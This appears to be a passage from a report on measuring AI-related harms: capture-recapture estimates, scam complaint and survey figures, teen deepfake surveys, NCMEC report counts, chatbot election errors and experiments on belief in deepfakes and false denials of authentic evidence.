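Mylius is working with the AI Incident Database on ways to borrow techniques from disease surveillance, according to Booth. One technique that epidemiologists use to estimate how many cases a register has missed is capture–recapture, which ecologists developed for counting animals. It needs two lists of the same kind of case. If the first has *n*₁ cases, the second has *n*₂ and *m* appear on both, the estimated total is

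*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose one database lists 300 deepfake scams from a given year, another lists 200, and 40 appear in both. The first database includes 40 of the second's 200 cases, or 20%. If it includes 20% of all scams, there were 1,500 in total. Together the two databases list 460 different scams, so about 1,040 are missing from both. Because the overlap is small, the 95% interval for the total is wide, from about 1,100 to 1,900.

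The calculation assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a case more likely to appear on the other. Incident databases violate this assumption because they draw on the same news. Suppose there were 10,000 scams, but journalists would only cover 1,000 of them. If one database lists 300 of those and the other independently lists 200, they share about 60. The formula then gives 300 × 200 / 60 = 1,000, which is the number of scams journalists would cover and leaves out the other 9,000.

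Poor matching causes the opposite error. The OECD's clusters split some events and merge others, so a researcher might recognise only 20 of the 40 shared cases, which would double the estimate to 3,000. The MIT tracker can't serve as a second list because all its cases come from the AI Incident Database, and the formula would therefore put the number of missing cases at zero.

The method would work better with a random sample as the second list. Auditors could draw posts at random from X, identify the misleading AI-generated ones and check how many have a Community Note. If 40 out of 500 misleading posts do, the rate is about 8%, and researchers can divide the total number of such posts with notes by 0.08 to estimate how many there are overall. Random selection removes the dependence between the lists, although fakes that both auditors and volunteers take for authentic would still go uncounted.

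There is no random sample of cloned-voice calls or of images passed around a school. Researchers could compare police reports with records from banks or child-safety hotlines, which don't depend on news coverage. But victims who report to one organization may be more likely to report to another, and those who tell nobody won't appear in any of these records.

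## Fraud, sexual deepfakes and chatbot errors: harms in private channels

Evidence about harm in phone calls, school group chats and chatbot conversations comes from victims' complaints, surveys, companies' reports on their own systems, and chatbots' answers to researchers' test questions. These sources can miss nearly all cases of a harm and can also count cases that never happened.

### Fraud: 22,364 complaints or half of all adults

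The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received just over a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) classifies 22,364 of these complaints, or 2.2%, as AI-related. The people who filed them lost $893 million, $632 million of it to investment scams. The FBI did not record AI involvement in 2023 or 2024, so the figures can't show a trend.

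Malwarebytes' *Face Value*, a June 2026 survey of 1,500 adults in the US, the UK, Austria, Germany and Switzerland, reports that 50% had encountered an AI-driven scam. The US figure was 56%, which would be about 145 million adults, some 6,500 times as many as complained to the FBI. Malwarebytes sells security software, so it benefits if people worry about scams.

Much of the gap comes from what Malwarebytes counted. Of the adults surveyed, 24% had received a personalised scam message in the past 12 months, and 22% said AI-generated photos or product reviews had misled them. Nineteen per cent said someone had used AI to manipulate their identity, and 16% had received a voice-cloned call that seemed to come from someone they knew. But a scammer with a stolen customer list can personalise a message without AI, and few people misled by an AI-generated product photo would report it to the FBI.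 Malwarebytes' post about the survey, *88% of people struggle to tell what’s real online* (2026), describes the 50% as people who "experienced some form of AI fraud or scam", which sounds more like losing money than receiving a message.

AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026) also found that 92% of US adults encounter a scam attempt at least once a month. The Malwarebytes figure therefore depends less on how many scams people receive than on how many they attribute to AI.

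### Why complaints miss most fraud

Most scam victims never tell the federal government. In Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026), a survey of more than 5,100 US adults, 5.8% said they had been victims of a financial scam in 2025, or about 15 million people nationwide. The survey covered all scams, with or without AI. Victims who told anyone usually told a bank or payment platform, and they reported only 13% of scams to federal law enforcement or the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. If the same rate held for AI-related scams, the FBI's 22,364 complaints would represent at least 172,000 cases.

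Scaling up the losses in the same way would give about $6.9 billion, but that is probably too high because people who lose a lot are more likely to complain. The average loss per FBI complaint was $20,699, although that includes businesses. In the Gallup survey, the average loss was about $4,500 and the median was $500. Gallup's total of $68 billion is also uncertain because it is based on roughly 300 victims. One more respondent with a $1 million loss would have added about $50 billion, unless Gallup limited the influence of extreme answers.

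Victims who do complain often can't know whether AI was involved. An email asking a company's accountant to pay a false invoice looks the same whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. A mother who gets a call that sounds like her son sobbing can learn that it was a fraud by asking him afterwards, but she still won't know whether the caller cloned his voice or just sobbed convincingly on a bad line, as fraudsters did before cloning existed.

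The FBI argues that the gap between the $632 million in AI-related investment losses and the more than $8 billion in all investment losses shows that many victims don't realise AI was involved. But the gap would be just as wide if victims noticed every use of AI and most scammers managed without it. Comparing types of crime gives better evidence:

| Type of crime | All complaints | AI-related | Share |
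|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Fake jobs and job applicants | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% |
| Romance scams and similar abuses of trust | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Fraudulent business emails | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |

Complaints mention AI most often in scams that use fake celebrity videos and least often in scams where the victim usually sees only text. Criminals have little reason to avoid using chatbots to write emails, so complaints about text scams probably mention AI less often because victims are less likely to notice it.

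The 6% for investment scams may be too high, though, because the FBI counts complaints "reporting AI-related information". Someone who lost money to a bogus "AI trading robot" could fit that description even if nobody used AI to deceive them. The FBI's breakdown by crime type also accounts for only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints, and the number of AI-related complaints involving cryptocurrency is 7,623 in one table and 8,712 in another.

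Even after allowing for these problems, the survey and FBI figures for calls with cloned voices are far apart. If the 16% in the Malwarebytes survey held for the US, about 42 million adults would have received such a call in a year. If one in 100 of them lost $500 and 13% of those losses reached the FBI, it would have recorded about $27 million. It recorded just over $5 million for "distress" scams, in which the caller pretends to be a relative in trouble. Either far fewer than one in 100 recipients lost money, or victims rarely report their losses, or many of the calls that people remember as clones were ordinary scams.

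### Sexual deepfakes: from 5% of teenagers to 36%

A person can be the subject of a sexual deepfake and never find out, whereas people who lose money to fraud eventually notice. Surveys therefore miss some deepfake victims, and they miss others who are too ashamed to report it. But survey results differ by far more than these omissions can explain.

Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in autumn 2024. It asked whether, to the best of their knowledge, anyone had ever used technology to create deepfake nudes of them. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) reports that 6% said yes, both overall and among those aged 13 to 17. Thorn thinks this is probably an undercount.

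*Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026) found a rate six times as high. Of 557 US teenagers surveyed in January 2025, 36.3% reported that a peer had made an AI-generated naked image of them without permission. Steel calls this a lower bound because the survey left out images made by adults.

Several features of the study make 36.3% hard to accept. Steel showed 9,098 parents a consent form with a copy of the questions, and only 967 agreed to let their child take part. Of the 936 young people who continued, 264 were outside the age range, which suggests the recruitment was loose. Participants answered on a five-point scale from "I have never done this" to "I have done this on a regular basis". Any answer except the first counted as a yes, so someone clicking at random would be counted as a yes 80% of the time.

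Careless clicking can't explain the whole result. If 15% of participants had answered at random, the rate among the others would still be 29%, and about 41% would have had to answer at random to bring it down to Thorn's 6%. But another of Steel's results is also much higher than a later survey's. In Steel's study, 55.3% of participants said they had made at least one image with tools that produce fake nudes, most often of themselves. Ten months later, only 8% of teenagers in a survey more than twice the size said they had ever made AI-generated nudes or sexual content.

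That larger survey is *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises families about media. The nonprofit surveyed 1,314 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in November and December 2025, with their parents' consent. Asked "Have you ever seen sexual content that you believed was AI-generated?", 44% said yes. Of those, 79% said they had come across it by accident.

Like the general surveys of AI content, this survey measures perceived exposure. One 15-year-old girl said the sexual content she sees while scrolling confuses her about what is real. Responses also cover content showing anyone from a fictional character to a classmate, so they are weak evidence of how many teenagers have been harmed.

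A follow-up question comes closer to that. Of the teenagers who had seen such content, 24% had seen it depicting themselves or people they knew, which is about 11% of all teenagers. The subtitle of Common Sense Media's (2026) press release omitted the restriction to teenagers who had seen such content and gave the figure as "almost a quarter" of teens.

In the same group, 11% or 12% had seen such content of themselves, which is about 5% of all teenagers. This is close to Thorn's 6%, although the two questions don't match exactly. The 5% can include teenagers who made the images of themselves, and it leaves out victims who have heard about an image but never seen it.

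| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Thorn, ages 13 to 20, 2024 | Someone made a deepfake nude of them, to the best of their knowledge | 6% |
| Steel, ages 13 to 17, January 2025 | A peer made an AI-generated naked image of them without permission | 36.3% |
| Common Sense Media, ages 13 to 17, late 2025 | Having seen sexual content they believed was AI-generated | 44% |
| Common Sense Media, same survey | Having seen such content depicting themselves | about 5% |
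| Malwarebytes, adults in five countries, March 2026 | Someone used AI to make sexually explicit content of them without permission | 10% |

Thorn also asked whether respondents personally knew someone who had been a target, which allows a rough check on its figure. If 6% of young people are victims, somebody with ten friends has a 46% chance of knowing at least one, yet only 13% said they did. Victims may be keeping quiet, since only 23% of those in the survey had told friends they knew offline. If victims tell their friends at that rate, the chance of having heard from at least one of ten friends is 1 − (1 − 0.06 × 0.23)¹⁰, or 13%. Ten friends is an assumption, and the 23% comes from only 82 victims, but the two answers are at least compatible.

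The 10% figure from the Malwarebytes survey deserves less weight. Respondents also reported online impersonation (11%), AI manipulation of their images (10%) and threats to release AI-generated explicit content (10%). Online impersonation can be as simple as copying a profile picture, so it should be much more common than the other three. The similar rates could mean that some respondents ticked every box.

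A survey can also appear to show a rise in harm when it has only added to the list of harms it counts. In Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), 34% of teenagers reported an "online sexual interaction" under the definition Thorn had always used in its yearly surveys, which mostly captured requests for nude photos and sexual messages. When Thorn added deepfake nudes, sexual extortion and the sharing of nude images, the figure rose to 45%. Comparing that 45% with an earlier year's result would show a surge caused by the broader definition.

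### A million reports that weren't about AI-generated abuse

In the US, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) collects reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from companies and the public through its CyberTipline. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The roughly twentyfold rise in reports from 2024 to 2025 does not necessarily mean that the amount of AI-generated abuse material grew as much.

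The newspapers drew that conclusion in July 2025, when The New York Times reported 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of the year under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, traces the mistake to a single checkbox. Companies could mark a report "Generative AI" for many reasons, such as a user generating an image, a user only typing a request for one, or the company finding old abuse photographs in a model's training data. Without further explanation, NCMEC couldn't tell these cases apart.

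In January 2026 Bloomberg's reporters found that Amazon had been scanning images from the public web before using them to train its AI models, and had reported every apparent match with known abuse material. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), "the vast majority" of the AI-related reports for 2025 came from Amazon. The company said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. From this, Pfefferkorn calculated that at least 78% of the AI-related reports in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated abuse images.

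Most of Amazon's reports did not involve abuse images of any kind. Amazon had set its scanner to flag even doubtful matches. After people reviewed the 1,098,047 reports from its training data, the company concluded that 4,376 were genuine and retracted the other 99.6% as false positives. Amazon says it scanned billions of items, so the scanner wrongly flagged at most about 0.1% of them. But genuine abuse images were so rare in the data that there were still about 250 false reports for each true one.

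NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (31 March 2026) includes 1.1 million Amazon reports in its total of 1.5 million, but its breakdown sets them aside as containing "no actionable information". Of the other reports, about 400,000, more than 145,000 concerned users who ran existing abuse files through AI tools, more than 30,000 concerned attempts to generate such material, and more than 7,000 concerned people who had generated or possessed it. For over 133,000, NCMEC couldn't determine how anyone had used AI.

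The increase remains when Amazon's reports are excluded. If none of the 2024 reports came from Amazon, reports from everyone else grew about sixfold, from 67,000 to 400,000. But Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports to the CyberTipline in 2024. If all of those carried the AI mark, reports from everyone else grew about elevenfold, from about 36,000 to 400,000. Neither figure measures how much abuse grew, because companies may also have become more willing to scan and report.

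The same form also undercounts AI-generated material. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff judged more than 158,000 images and videos in the reports to be AI-generated, while companies had marked only about 11,000. The firmest count of victims is much smaller. In 2024 and 2025, NCMEC counted more than 275 identified children directly victimised by AI-generated abuse material. Thorn's 6%, applied to the roughly 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17, would be about 1.3 million. The surveys include images that only a few classmates saw and that never reached a company or police force, while NCMEC's figure covers only children who were identified.

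### Chatbot errors: a third of answers, but how much harm?

A chatbot's mistake reaches one person in a private conversation, so researchers look for mistakes by questioning the chatbots themselves. Demos tested ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Google AI Overviews, Grok and Replika on a single day before the Scottish election of May 2026. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services*, 34.1% of the answers contained factual errors. The chatbots got the date of the election wrong, gave false information about whether voters needed identification, and invented a candidate and an expenses scandal.

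In a test like this, researchers know the true answers and can count errors without relying on anyone's memory. The result is good evidence that the services were unreliable on the questions Demos asked. It doesn't measure the share of voters who were misled, because the test's mix of questions and services differs from the mix people actually use.

Suppose the five services gave wrong answers to 20%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 60% of a tester's questions, an average of 34%. If 80% of real questions went to the two most accurate services, 10% to the middle one and 5% to each of the others, 24% of real answers would be wrong. If 80% went to the least accurate service and 5% to each of the others, about 54% would be wrong. The choice of questions also matters, since a tester looking for weaknesses may ask about obscure candidates more often than voters do.

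If each answer has a 34.1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, someone who asks five questions has an 88% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. In polling for Demos, 20% of UK adults, or more than ten million people, said they had used a chatbot or AI search to find information about the elections. Many of them probably received some false information.

Most errors don't lead to harm, however. Suppose a tenth of those ten million people asked for the election date, 5% of them got a wrong one, and 2% of those never saw the right one on a poll card, a poster or the news. Then 1,000 people would have been at risk of missing the vote. Testing prompts can measure only the 5%. Estimating the tenth requires records of what people ask, and estimating the 2% requires following up the people who got a wrong date. An invented scandal is harder to trace, because a voter who believes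 it may never come across a correction.

The harm also depends on what people would have done without the chatbot. A wrong date from a chatbot harms people who would otherwise have read an official election website, but those who would have asked a friend or relied on social media might have been misinformed anyway. In a poll for Demos, 49% of people said they did not trust chatbots for information about elections, the same share that distrusted social media. Distrustful users are more likely to check an answer, but the people who used chatbots for this probably trusted them more than the average adult did.

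Chatbot companies are best placed to measure chatbot errors about elections because they hold the conversations. Checking a random sample, with personal details removed, would show how often people ask about elections, what they ask, and how often the answers are wrong. Customer ratings couldn't replace this checking, because a voter who gets a prompt, polite reply with the wrong election date may rate it highly and not discover the mistake until the polls have closed.

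## Experiments on belief in fakes and doubt about authentic evidence

Counts of how many people saw a fake video or got a wrong answer from a chatbot don't measure how many believed it, and some of those who believe a false claim would have believed it anyway. To isolate the effect, researchers choose at random who sees the item, so the people who see it and the people who don't are alike on average in age, politics, suspicion and everything else. If 30% of those who watched a fake video accept its claim, compared with 22% of those who didn't, the effect of the video is eight percentage points.

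Random assignment also removes the survey problem of distrustful people reporting more deepfakes without having seen more, because the researchers know who saw what.

Researchers often express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Experiments provide this kind of causal evidence only for factors that researchers assign at random. If participants arrive with different levels of confidence or suspicion, a link between those traits and their beliefs is a correlation, even within an experiment.

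### Realistic images and false headlines

Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, showed 212 US adults 20 false headlines with AI-generated pictures and 20 true headlines with real photographs. They took the AI pictures from a Reddit community for Midjourney users and wrote matching headlines about subjects such as animals, accidents and natural disasters. Participants rated, on scales from 0 to 10, how realistic each picture was and how much evidence it gave for its headline, and then how much they believed the headline.

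Belief in a false headline was 0.36 points higher for each extra point of realism and 0.29 points higher for each extra point of evidence. Participants rated their belief at 4.1 on average for false headlines and 4.8 for true ones, so they barely distinguished between the two.

Participants themselves rated how realistic the pictures were, which weakens the case that realism caused the belief. Someone who already finds a story plausible may rate its picture as more realistic because of that. Every headline also came with a picture when participants first judged it, so the experiment can't show how much a picture adds to belief in a headline.

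In *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI*, Farooq and de Vreese (2025) randomly assigned 292 UK participants to see either realistic or less realistic images, some AI-generated and some not, for ten seconds each. Participants were more likely to judge an AI-generated image authentic if it looked realistic, but they were less confident in that judgement. How emotional the image was made no significant difference. This is better evidence that realism causes acceptance, although the researchers asked whether the image was authentic, not whether participants believed a claim.

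Participants then saw the verdict of the detector Hive and could change their answers. How much they relied on it depended on how realistic the image was and how confident they had been. Farooq and de Vreese chose Hive because it was right about every image in the study, so the result doesn't show what people do when a detector is wrong, as Hive was about the Netanyahu video.

Guo and colleagues also tested corrections. After participants read which headlines were false, their average belief in those headlines fell from 4.1 to 2.1, and it fell about as far for realistic pictures as for unrealistic ones. But the instructions told participants to base their new ratings on the corrections, so the drop partly measures whether they remembered the corrections. A week later the researchers asked participants only which headlines the study had corrected, so the study doesn't show whether belief rose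 again.

### Whether AI fakes persuade more than ordinary falsehoods

Two survey experiments with 5,724 respondents in autumn 2020 found that deepfake videos were no more deceptive than other fake news, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The deepfakes made people think worse of the politician they depicted, but other fake news and attack advertisements made with decades-old technology had a similar effect. Lucas, one of the researchers, thought partisanship explained more than the technology, because people doubt a scandal that reflects badly on their own party whatever the evidence.

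Newer fakes are more effective on some measures. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes an experiment in which people saw invented political events among other stories. Six per cent falsely remembered the event after reading about it, 14% after hearing or watching a homemade deepfake, and 25% after a better deepfake made with a paid service. The paid service added more (11 points) than the switch from text to a homemade deepfake (8 points). But people's political attitudes shifted only slightly, and with one of the two invented events the researchers found no shift.

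In June 2026, researchers at Utah Valley University reported that deepfakes changed voters' opinions as effectively as authentic media, and that a viewer had roughly an 84% chance of believing one, according to TechBuzz News (2026). If a fake confession works as well as a real one, a forger can do serious damage, but this comparison doesn't show what AI added. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the fake video with the same lie told in text or in a conventionally edited clip, as the 2020 team did. The 84% also means little without the share of viewers who believe an authentic video.

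These results, together with the earlier experiment in which AI-written propaganda changed opinions about as much as human-written propaganda, suggest that AI does more to make convincing lies easier to produce than to make them more persuasive. That could change as fakes improve, because the 2020 result concerns tools that are now six years old.

A fake can do damage even when people don't believe it. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports that deepfakes lowered support for a candidate even among viewers who suspected the footage was fake, and that fact-checks did not fully restore that support. Counting only the people who take a fake for authentic would miss this damage, and a high hit rate in detecting fakes is therefore weaker protection than it seems.

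### Confidence and willingness to share

In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked 973 US adults to watch 18 silent videos of everyday scenes, half of them AI-generated. After each video, participants said whether AI had made it, how sure they were, and, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to share it in a chat with family or friends. Most were reluctant to share, and the average rating was 2.4.

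The researchers measured three kinds of overconfidence. Overestimation is expecting to get more answers right than one does, overplacement is ranking oneself too high compared with others, and overprecision is being surer of particular judgements than one's accuracy justifies. On average, participants ranked themselves 12.8 percentile points too high, while average overestimation and overprecision were close to zero. When the researchers considered all three together, only overprecision was still linked to sharing. Participants who were one standard deviation higher in overprecision were 0.33 points more willing to share.

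Overconfident participants were more willing to share a video they took for real and less willing to share one they took for AI-generated. This makes sense if people are more likely to act on a judgement when they feel certain of it.

The study randomized which videos people saw but not how confident they were, so it can't show that overconfidence causes sharing. Its measure of overconfidence also mixes confidence with error. For each video, the researchers subtracted 100 points from a participant's certainty if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, so someone who was 60% sure scored −40 or +60. Whether the answer was right accounts for more than four-fifths of the variation in scores between individual answers. A better test would give a random half of participants feedback that lowered their confidence, then compare what the two halves shared. The study also measured intentions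 to share, not actual sharing, and forwarding some AI-generated videos, such as one of a cat, does little harm.

### Politicians who call true evidence fake

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read about or watched a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, made an insensitive or embarrassing statement. The researchers randomly assigned the politician's response, which in most of the experiments was either silence or a false claim that the report was misinformation. One version of the claim stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and the other blamed political opponents. When the evidence was a video, the politician called it a deepfake.

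With written reports, the false claims raised support for the politician across four experiments, by 0.17 standard deviations for the claim about uncertainty and 0.21 for the claim that blamed opponents. In the first experiment, 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false claim. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat less hostile.

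For video, three of the four tests found no significant gain. In the fourth, run in November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. By then only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in early 2021, which might have made the excuse more believable. But the later experiment also took place just after a national election and recruited people from a different website.

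Schiff and colleagues note that the wording of the denials may explain part of the gap between text and video. A politician who denies a written story claims only that it is untrue, but one who calls a video a deepfake claims that somebody fabricated it, which is harder to believe.

The written denials also worked without any mention of AI-generated video, so it is unclear how much of their benefit depends on fakes. In one experiment, 2,996 people read a misinformation claim, a plain denial or an apology. The misinformation claim produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology, but its advantage over the plain denial was small enough to be due to chance. Politicians may gain about as much from an ordinary lie as from blaming fake news. Widespread talk of fakes may also have made ordinary lies more effective, but the experiment couldn't test this.

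In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found a large benefit to politicians from dismissing genuine video as a deepfake. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in a German sample, most of them students, genuine footage of one of two US politicians slurring their words. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology, a difference of about one standard deviation. They were also more inclined to think someone had manipulated the video.

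| Experiment | Evidence | What the false claim was compared with | Gain for the politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and colleagues, 2021–22 | Text | No response | 0.17 to 0.21 standard deviations in support |
| Schiff and colleagues, 2021 | Video | No response | None detected |
| Schiff and colleagues, November 2022 | Video | No response | 0.14 when blaming opponents, otherwise none detected |
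| Schiff and colleagues, October 2021 | Text | Apology | 0.10 |
| Grohmann and colleagues, 2024 | Video | Apology | About 1.0 in leadership ratings |

The two teams' video results don't necessarily conflict, because the comparisons differ. In the apology, the politicians admit to being drunk at work, which bears directly on whether they seem reliable. Participants who read the deepfake claim rated the politicians at about 4.2, near the middle of the scale, where one might expect people to place a stranger. Those who read the apology rated them at about 3.0. Much of the difference may therefore come from the apology lowering the ratings. A third group that read no response would show whether it did.

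In both teams' experiments, politicians also seem to have gained for reasons other than people doubting the evidence. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that only about a sixth of the gain came from people judging the video to be manipulated. Schiff and colleagues found no significant fall in belief in three of their experiments. But when they asked more clearly whether the politician really said the words, belief fell from 44% with no response to 36% or 35% with a false claim. Some participants may have liked the defiance, or taken the denial as a reason to give the politician the benefit of the doubt.

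Neither team found that a single false claim lowered people's general trust in the media, except that Schiff and colleagues measured slightly lower trust after a false claim than after an apology. The apology may have raised trust, because it confirmed that the journalists were right.

### Warnings, labels and spontaneous suspicion

Well-intentioned warnings can also make people doubt authentic material. Ternovski and colleagues' warnings about deepfakes had this effect, and Grohmann and colleagues cite research in which warnings about misinformation lowered the credibility of accurate news.

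Suspicion can also arise without a warning. In August 2026 Nielsen Norman Group, a company that studies how people use websites, published a comparison of web pages with AI-generated pictures and with stock photographs. *AI Images Only Lose Trust Once Someone Suspects They're Fake* (2026), an AI-generated article in the design magazine Pipeline Mag, reports that people trusted both kinds of page equally unless they suspected that a picture was AI-generated. Those who did suspect it trusted the page less, even if the picture was a real photograph. One participant dismissed a photograph of real people as another fake, although the researchers had asked only whether participants trusted the company.

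At least one person therefore raised a false alarm unprompted, which can't happen in tests that tell participants to look for fakes. But the researchers did not randomly assign suspicion, so the lower trust may have come first. Someone who already distrusts a company may look harder for faults in its pictures.

Pipeline Mag describes another study in which an "AI-generated" watermark made images seem less authentic, while a "human-generated" label had no effect. If that holds more widely, a photographer can't restore trust in a real picture by labelling it human-generated.

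Asking people to look closely at a picture might work better than giving them a general warning. Guo and colleagues recruited a second group of 150 people who judged the headlines without first rating the pictures. The group that had rated the pictures believed the false headlines slightly less (4.1 against 4.4), and both groups believed the true headlines equally. This suggests that looking closely at a picture can reduce belief in false headlines without increasing doubt about true ones. However, the difference is small, and the researchers recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people at random.

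Cuihua Shen, a professor of communication at UC Davis who co-wrote the study on overconfidence, argues that people now have to question everything they see, which takes mental effort they saved when they could generally trust it. She attributes the problem to platforms. The experiments here don't measure that effort, which could be considerable, since someone who spent 30 seconds checking each of 200 posts would need an hour and 40 minutes.

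### Sudan: comments on a fake recording and a real one

Experiments about scandals involving strangers may not predict how people react to leaders they know during a crisis that affects them. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) compares comments on two X posts during the war in Sudan between the army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group.

In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter posted a recording in which Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, appeared to order an attack on civilians. The fact-checkers Beam Reports found that it was AI-generated. Mohamed classified 106 of the most-liked comments and judged that 82.1% distrusted the post and 9.4% trusted it.

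The second recording, a leaked conversation, was authentic. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that AI had produced it. Of 105 comments on his post, 91.4% rejected his claim and only two accepted it.

Commenters therefore seem to have been right both times, but rarely because they had detected AI. Mohamed assigned up to three themes to each distrustful comment. For the fake recording, 10.3% of the themes concerned AI and 37% concerned distrust of the presenter. These percentages are consistent with 146 themes across 87 comments, with 15 of the themes about AI, so at most about one distrustful comment in six mentioned that the recording might be artificial.

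The fake also seems to have deceived more people than the 9.4% who trusted the post. Mohamed counted a comment as distrustful if it rejected either the recording or the story around it. The themes include 24 cases in which commenters accepted the recording, or at least didn't dispute it, and objected only to the presenter's interpretation, for instance by arguing that the army had good reason to occupy the buildings. If we add these 24 to the ten who trusted the post, up to 34 of the 106 commenters (32%) may have taken the fake for authentic.

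Many commenters on the authentic recording discussed AI. Some thought the overlapping voices were beyond what the technology could do at the time. Better voice tools make that argument weaker every year, so the same people might find a similar excuse more believable today.

Both results could also come from a simple rule of disbelieving whoever posted. Many commenters accused the presenter, an outsider, of bias, and others pointed to Ardol's poor reputation. Someone who followed this rule would have been right about both recordings without assessing the recordings themselves, but the rule would fail if a trusted politician made a false denial.

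The percentages describe roughly a hundred prominent comments on each of two posts, so they can't serve as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for Sudanese users. Mohamed also warns about inferring beliefs from comments. People write comments to insult, joke or show loyalty, and commenters are probably more political than people who scroll past. Choosing the most-liked comments favours popular opinions, and Mohamed removed comments with profanity, which may have been the angriest.

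A survey about another episode found much more doubt. Early in the war, supporters of the army spread the claim that the paramilitary leader Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, was dead and that videos of him were AI-generated. According to Mohamed, Beam Reports later questioned 378 people who had heard the rumour and then seen a video of Hemedti. Only 52.6% believed the video was real, and the rest rejected it or were unsure.

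### When a false alarm is the harm

If a pollster had asked those 378 people whether they had seen a deepfake of a politician, some would have said yes because they had mistaken a genuine video of Hemedti for one. Those answers would be errors in a survey of exposure to deepfakes, but they are the data a researcher needs to measure damage to trust in authentic evidence.

Pollsters who trace what people saw could therefore use false alarms to measure doubt about authentic evidence. Suppose 300 of 1,000 respondents report seeing a political deepfake, and checks show that 200 saw a deepfake while 100 saw only authentic clips. The share with a confirmed sighting is 20%, not 30%, and at least 10% of respondents rejected authentic political material. Publishing only the corrected total would hide that second result.

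Some false alarms do almost no harm, such as mistaking a real cat video for an AI-generated one. But police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of high school cheerleaders vaping, and forensic experts later found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the video. The officer who arrested her had relied on his "naked eye". A useful measure would therefore be the share of viewers who reject authentic material that matters.

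Even when people doubt a true story, AI may not be the cause. In Schiff and colleagues' clearest test, 56% of people did not say they believed the true story when the politician gave no response, compared with 64% when the politician falsely called it misinformation. The claim's effect was the eight-point difference, which could be measured only by comparing randomly assigned groups. Attributing the full 64% to the claim would overstate its effect eightfold.

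### From an effect to a number of people

Turning an experiment's result into a national estimate requires several more assumptions. Suppose a fake video about a candidate gets three million views and, in an experiment, watching it turned five in every 100 people against the candidate.

| Step | Assumption | Voters |
|---|---|---|
| Reached by the video | Three million views, three per voter | 1,000,000 |
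| Watched enough to take in the claim | 40% | 400,000 |
| Turned against the candidate | 5%, from the experiment | 20,000 |
| Still against the candidate on polling day | Half | 10,000 |

Multiplying the 5% by the number of views would give 150,000, or 15 times as many. This mistake is easy to make because platform audits usually give the number of views rather than the number of viewers.

The 40% is there because experiments pay participants to watch the whole clip, while people on a real feed can swipe it away. Those who do stay may also be different. If most of them already disliked the candidate, the video would change fewer votes than the experiment suggests. Real viewers also see who posted the video and what others say about it, whereas Schiff and colleagues cropped news banners out of their clips to keep the conditions comparable.

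The assumption that half the effect lasts until polling day is also a guess, because many researchers measure attitudes within minutes of exposure. The experiment on invented political events followed up after one week, which is better but still short for a campaign that lasts months. Repeated exposure could instead strengthen a belief that would be weak after a single viewing.

Old fakes introduce an error whose direction is harder to guess. Das reported that people catch images from recent generators less often than images from early ones, so an experiment with old images probably understates how many people new images would fool. But viewers may also have become more suspicious since then, which would reduce the effect of fakes and increase the effect of false denials.

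The uncertainties in each step multiply, so the middle estimate of 10,000 voters is much less precise than it looks. If between 20% and 60% of voters take in the claim, between 2% and 8% of those change their minds, and between a quarter and three-quarters of the effect lasts, the video could have turned anywhere from 1,000 to 36,000 voters against the candidate.

Chance adds uncertainty even when every assumption is right. With 500 people in each group and opinion about evenly split, an estimated effect of five percentage points has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the true effect could be zero. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 19,000 people per group, more than Schiff and colleagues recruited for all five experiments together. Small experiments can reliably detect only large effects. Grohmann and colleagues calculated that theirs could reliably detect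 differences of 0.42 standard deviations or more, about twice the gains that Schiff and colleagues measured.

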